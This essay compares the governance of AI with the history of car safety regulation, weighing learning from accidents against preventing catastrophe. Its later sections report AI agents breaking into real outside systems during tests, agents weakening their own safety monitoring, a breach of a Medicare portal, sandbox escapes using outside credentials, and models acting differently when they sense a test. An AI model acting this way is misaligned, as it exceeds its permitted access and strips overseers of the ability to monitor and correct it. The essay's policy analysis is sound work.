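Most people killed in road crashes today live outside rich countries. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts road deaths at 1.16 million in 2025. Adhiambo's *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually* (2026) reports a higher figure from the Global Burden of Disease study, 1.34 million for 2023. The 21% in WHO's headline is the fall since 2011 in deaths relative to population. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to iRAP's *WHO new data*.

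Low- and middle-income countries have about 60% of the world's vehicles and 92% of its road deaths, according to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026). In the decade to 2021, road deaths fell by 36% in WHO's European region and rose by 17% in its African region. More than half of the people killed on the world's roads were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and many of them never had the benefit of a car.

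Miner, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Car harm*, estimate that cars and the system built around them have killed 60 to 80 million people, about as many as the two World Wars, and cause one in every 34 deaths today. These figures include crashes involving lorries, buses and motorcycles, as well as deaths from air pollution and some lead exposure. They acknowledge that cars connect isolated towns and help people with disabilities, but they deliberately don't weigh harms against benefits, so their total doesn't show whether people are better off overall. Gates's phrase seems right for most people in rich countries, but it is much harder to defend for pedestrians in countries where road deaths have risen.

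Every rule on Gates's list deals with crashes, but cars posed other dangers too. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that regulators tend to manage the risks they already know. Early laws required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each car, because officials were used to the danger of runaway horses. Carbon emissions, which the essay treats as the gravest risk from cars, became a known danger much later. The essay uses this history to warn against hasty regulation, but the history is as much a problem for anyone who relies on learning from accidents. A crash happens at a known time and place, usually with an obvious victim, whereas nobody could trace harm from carbon dioxide back to a single car.

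### What made it possible to learn from crashes

Six features of cars and roads helped people make rules in response to crashes, but nobody can tell from a single history whether all six were necessary.

1. Each accident was small. A crash killed a few people at most, so the country could afford to make mistakes and correct them later, even when a correction took 20 years.
2. Accidents were frequent, and officials could count them. With tens of thousands of deaths a year, researchers could compare cars that had a safety device with cars that lacked it, or states that had a law with states that didn't.
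3. Engineers could reproduce the causes of injury in tests. They could drive a car into a barrier with a dummy inside, change the steering column and do it again.
4. The product changed slowly. The passive-restraint rule that the government proposed in 1969 still made sense for the cars of 1986.
5. The manufacturers were few and easy to identify. NHTSA knew which companies had to comply with a standard, and which one had to repair a faulty part.
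6. Governments controlled their own roads. Connecticut could set a speed limit, and Graubünden could keep cars out altogether, without waiting for their neighbours to do the same.

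## Where critics say AI differs from cars, and the replies

Few critics seem to have responded specifically to Gates's car comparison. Elon Musk mocked him on social media in 2023, writing "His understanding of A.I. was limited. Still is", but Fortune (2023) describes that as a response to an earlier essay, and Musk gave no argument. Bryson objects to Gates's 2026 position. Most of the criticism addresses the same argument made by other people, and some of it predates Gates's essay.

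RealClearMarkets' *AI Doomsayers Should Not Fear Human Progress* (2023) also makes the argument. It opens with the modern seat belt, which the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed in 1959 and which has saved an estimated one million lives. It mentions that the belt arrived about five decades after the Model T, a delay that critics would count in their favor.

### When one mistake is too many

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, used cars to argue the opposite before Gates made his comparison. In his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he said that people invented the car, "screwed up a bunch of times", and then invented the traffic light, the seat belt and the air bag. He accepts that this worked. But for nuclear weapons, or for AI that matches people at every task, he thinks "learning from mistakes is a lousy strategy", because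 people may get only one try. In an essay for NPR, carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017), he describes a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and says seat belts helped to win that race when the technology was weaker.

His 2017 book *Life 3.0* argues that learning from accidents is worthwhile as long as they are few and small enough for the benefits to outweigh them. As technology becomes more powerful, the worst possible accident gets bigger, until a single one could outweigh all the benefits. Cars never came near that point. In the worst years, crashes killed more than 50,000 Americans a year, but a few at a time, and everyone else could benefit from what researchers learned from the wreckage.

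The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general case in 2002 in *Existential Risks*, which sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, while an existential risk is global and terminal. He lists car accidents with Chernobyl, influenza and the world wars as types of disaster that have happened often enough for people to learn to manage them by trial and error. With an existential risk, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors."

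Bostrom adds that people may not take such a risk seriously enough, because nobody has ever seen one come true. Congress acted on car safety in 1966, after decades of deaths and a scandal that put them on the front pages. Politicians have much less reason to act on a danger that has had no victims so far.

In March 2023, Gates named *Life 3.0* and Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* among three books that had shaped his thinking about AI. His best defence is that his July essay set aside AI with goals of its own. But it did not set aside AI-designed bioweapons, which he mentioned as a reason not to pause AI development. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people in one release, and an AI could help design it without having goals of its own. By January 2026, Gates considered this a greater risk than a natural pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Setting aside AI with its own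 goals therefore removes Tegmark's most extreme example but does not answer the argument.

The sociologist Steve Fuller rejects the premise that humanity might not recover from a mistake. Writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he thinks humans lack the power to build a weapon that would annihilate everyone but are strong enough to recover from their errors. Even if he is right about extinction, a recoverable disaster can still be a terrible way to learn something.

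The economist Robin Hanson has a better objection in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*. He argues that technology has mostly improved gradually, so it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems before trying to prevent them. He doubts that the need for prevention is generally growing, and he thinks excessive caution killed nuclear power. He also points out that Tegmark's argument requires AI to be a huge outlier, a technology that could kill everyone the first time anything goes wrong. Hanson finds the book's support for this weak because it rests largely on Tegmark's suspicion that a simple design for a much better mind exists, and that one team could find it and stay ahead.

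Much of the disagreement is about whether small AI failures will come before large ones. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, people should see minor accidents first and be able to learn from them, much as they did with car crashes, but otherwise a disaster could happen before there is any clear warning.

Tegmark's alternative is what he calls safety engineering. He says that before Apollo 11, NASA systematically thought through everything that could go wrong. NASA did, but it also learned from a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. It then redesigned the hatch and replaced much of the flammable material in the cabin. NASA could learn from the fire as well as plan ahead because the harm was limited to one crew.

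### Decades for cars, months for AI models

The US government proposed passive restraints in 1969, and about two decades passed before all new cars had them. The AI company Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An AI rule that took two decades would apply to models that nobody had imagined when officials began drafting it. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that Gates, too, now gives speed as one of his reasons for distrusting historical analogies.

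The fullest reply comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued since 2025 that AI is a normal technology, like electricity and the Internet. They accept that it may transform society, but they distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the time people take to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much out of electric power, because owners had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

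Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. They cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis that did well in development but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators can make them more so. On this view, the release of new models every few months matters less than it seems, because lawmakers need to keep up with hospitals and banks, which change slowly.

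Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects.

That answer is good for AI in hospitals but weaker for crime, since criminals can adopt AI without institutional approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is marketing or phishing, so they would rely on email filters, better-protected software and, against bioweapons, controls on materials and equipment. They call the general approach resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations,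 which they consider unenforceable and likely to create single points of failure.

Resilience partly resembles the best ideas in car safety, such as seat belts and padded dashboards, which make crashes survivable rather than prevent them. But car safety mostly came after the harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor want much of the protection in place before it. So although they argue for treating AI as a normal technology, they don't want to wait and see what happens.

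Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, where they think both markets and regulators have done badly. When a car fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers. Researchers still disagree about what harm social media's recommendation algorithms do.

### Aims, and tests

A car has no aims of its own, and three of the rules on Gates's list (speed limits, licences and drunk-driving laws) apply to the driver, whom a court can fine or jail. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, can take steps that no person chose.

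Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions.

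One reply is that these were human errors with ordinary remedies. Someone misconfigured a test, and the models were roughly following their instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving any system only the access its task requires, and they expect organisations to trust AI with important work only after it has proved reliable on less important tasks. But they also argue that risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it, whereas these break-ins happened during testing, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to trust the system.

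Another possible reply is that engineers can treat an AI agent as the car safety reformers of 1966 treated drivers, by assuming that it will sometimes misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. But drivers also defeated equipment that got in their way, and AI agents have started to do something similar. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported that month in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

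A related problem is that an AI model may detect signs of a test and behave differently, which a car in a crash test cannot do. Some other car tests do have this problem, however. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use. But Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, and investigators could find and read it. An AI model can recognise a test without being programmed to, so there may be no such code to find.

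### Copies and borders

Governments have much less control over AI than over cars, because people can copy a model and run it anywhere. Connecticut could set a speed limit without New York's agreement. Control is especially hard when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Gates's January 2026 warning was about terrorists using open-source tools of this kind. Once strangers have saved a model on their own computers, nobody can recall it the way NHTSA could recall millions of cars, each of which had a physical location and a registered owner.

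A model that stays on its developer's own machines is easier to fix or withdraw than a car. The 1968 standards did nothing for cars that people already owned, whereas a company that runs its own model can change it for every user in an afternoon, or switch it off. The objection from borders therefore depends heavily on how developers release their models, which laws can influence.

Bostrom thought that existential risks might require international action, and that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to take it. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about accidents, at least outside the military. They compare careless use of AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. A badly run reactor mostly harms the country that built it, so no country gains by racing to have the least safe one. Their comparison excludes cyberattacks on other countries. An AI agent that accidentally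 enters a foreign computer system does not fit neatly into either category.

### Judging by results

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026) that people have learned the wrong lesson from cars. Two bills in 2017 would have created a federal framework for driverless cars. Safety advocates warned that the public would become crash test dummies, and Congress passed neither bill. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. The essay concedes that the bills would not have saved all of them, but it argues that delay also causes deaths, an "invisible graveyard" that cautious regulators never have to confront. Its rule for AI is that "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance."

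The point about delay is a good one, and Tegmark makes it himself in his NPR essay, where he asks why people should keep losing relatives in crashes that self-driving cars could prevent.

The history is less convincing. Frazier and Thierer write that there was already "clear evidence" in 2017 that driverless cars were safer than the average driver in many situations. Such evidence takes a lot of driving to collect. If a fleet has no deaths at all, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible number at about three. To show with 95% confidence that it was safer than today's 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need:

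3 ÷ 1.10 × 100,000,000 ≈ 273 million miles

Cars from Waymo, the leading self-driving car company, had driven about 4 million miles on public roads by late 2017. Measuring injury rates takes fewer miles than measuring death rates because injuries are more common, but nobody could have known then how many lives the cars would save. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona.

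The evidence on self-driving cars is much better now, and it came from letting them drive under supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Cruise, one of Waymo's rivals, fell behind largely because it lost its licence to operate. That supports governing by results where they can be measured in miles and crashes. There is no such record for engineered pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that insurers can price a car policy from past accidents, but nobody has a comparable set of AI catastrophes, so estimates of the risk are personal judgements that vary enormously. They conclude that governments shouldn't base costly restrictions on such estimates. Tegmark and Bostrom, however, think it is a mistake to wait for such a record.

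Two weeks after Gates published his essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also compared AI to cars when he argued that new models should pass safety tests before the public could use them. He told a US Senate subcommittee that AI models would be like cars and aeroplanes, very useful but lethal if badly designed or misused. Aeroplanes are the better example of testing before release, because the Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal standards, and they need no official approval to sell it.

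### Have the incidents of 2026 worked like early crashes?

AI had many accidents in 2026. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government heard about it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

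These incidents did little harm compared with car crashes, and at least one company seems to have learned from them quickly. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed space for running software. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and its successor did so in 3.1%, a faster improvement than any car standard achieved. However, the newer model's outputs suggested that it might be in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

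Gates is less impressed with the industry. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI companies used to name events that would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for bioweapons, but ignored those events when they happened. He thinks the companies are going "full speed ahead" and trusting that the benefits will outweigh the harm. If he is right, they are fixing individual faults without slowing down, roughly as carmakers did before 1966.

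The public record on AI depends heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose. Car groups were also involved in the accident records of the 1920s, but crashes happened in the street, where anyone could see them. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, hardly anyone outside the company can see it, and the Australian government didn't notice one such break-in for about three months.

The lessons from such accidents are also limited. A crash at 30 miles an hour resembles one at 60, so engineers could learn about severe crashes from milder ones. Companies can learn how to contain their agents from a break-in at a data portal, but they can learn little from it about how to stop a pathogen.

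*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is stricter than anything American carmakers face. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

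Some rules came before these incidents. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Frazier and Thierer count more than 1,500 other AI proposals pending before American lawmakers. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop and launch leading models, while the three federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

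Unlike cars, AI has some rules before its first mass-casualty accident. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The first federal car standards took effect about 16 months after the 1966 Act, and carmakers were still selling much the same cars then.
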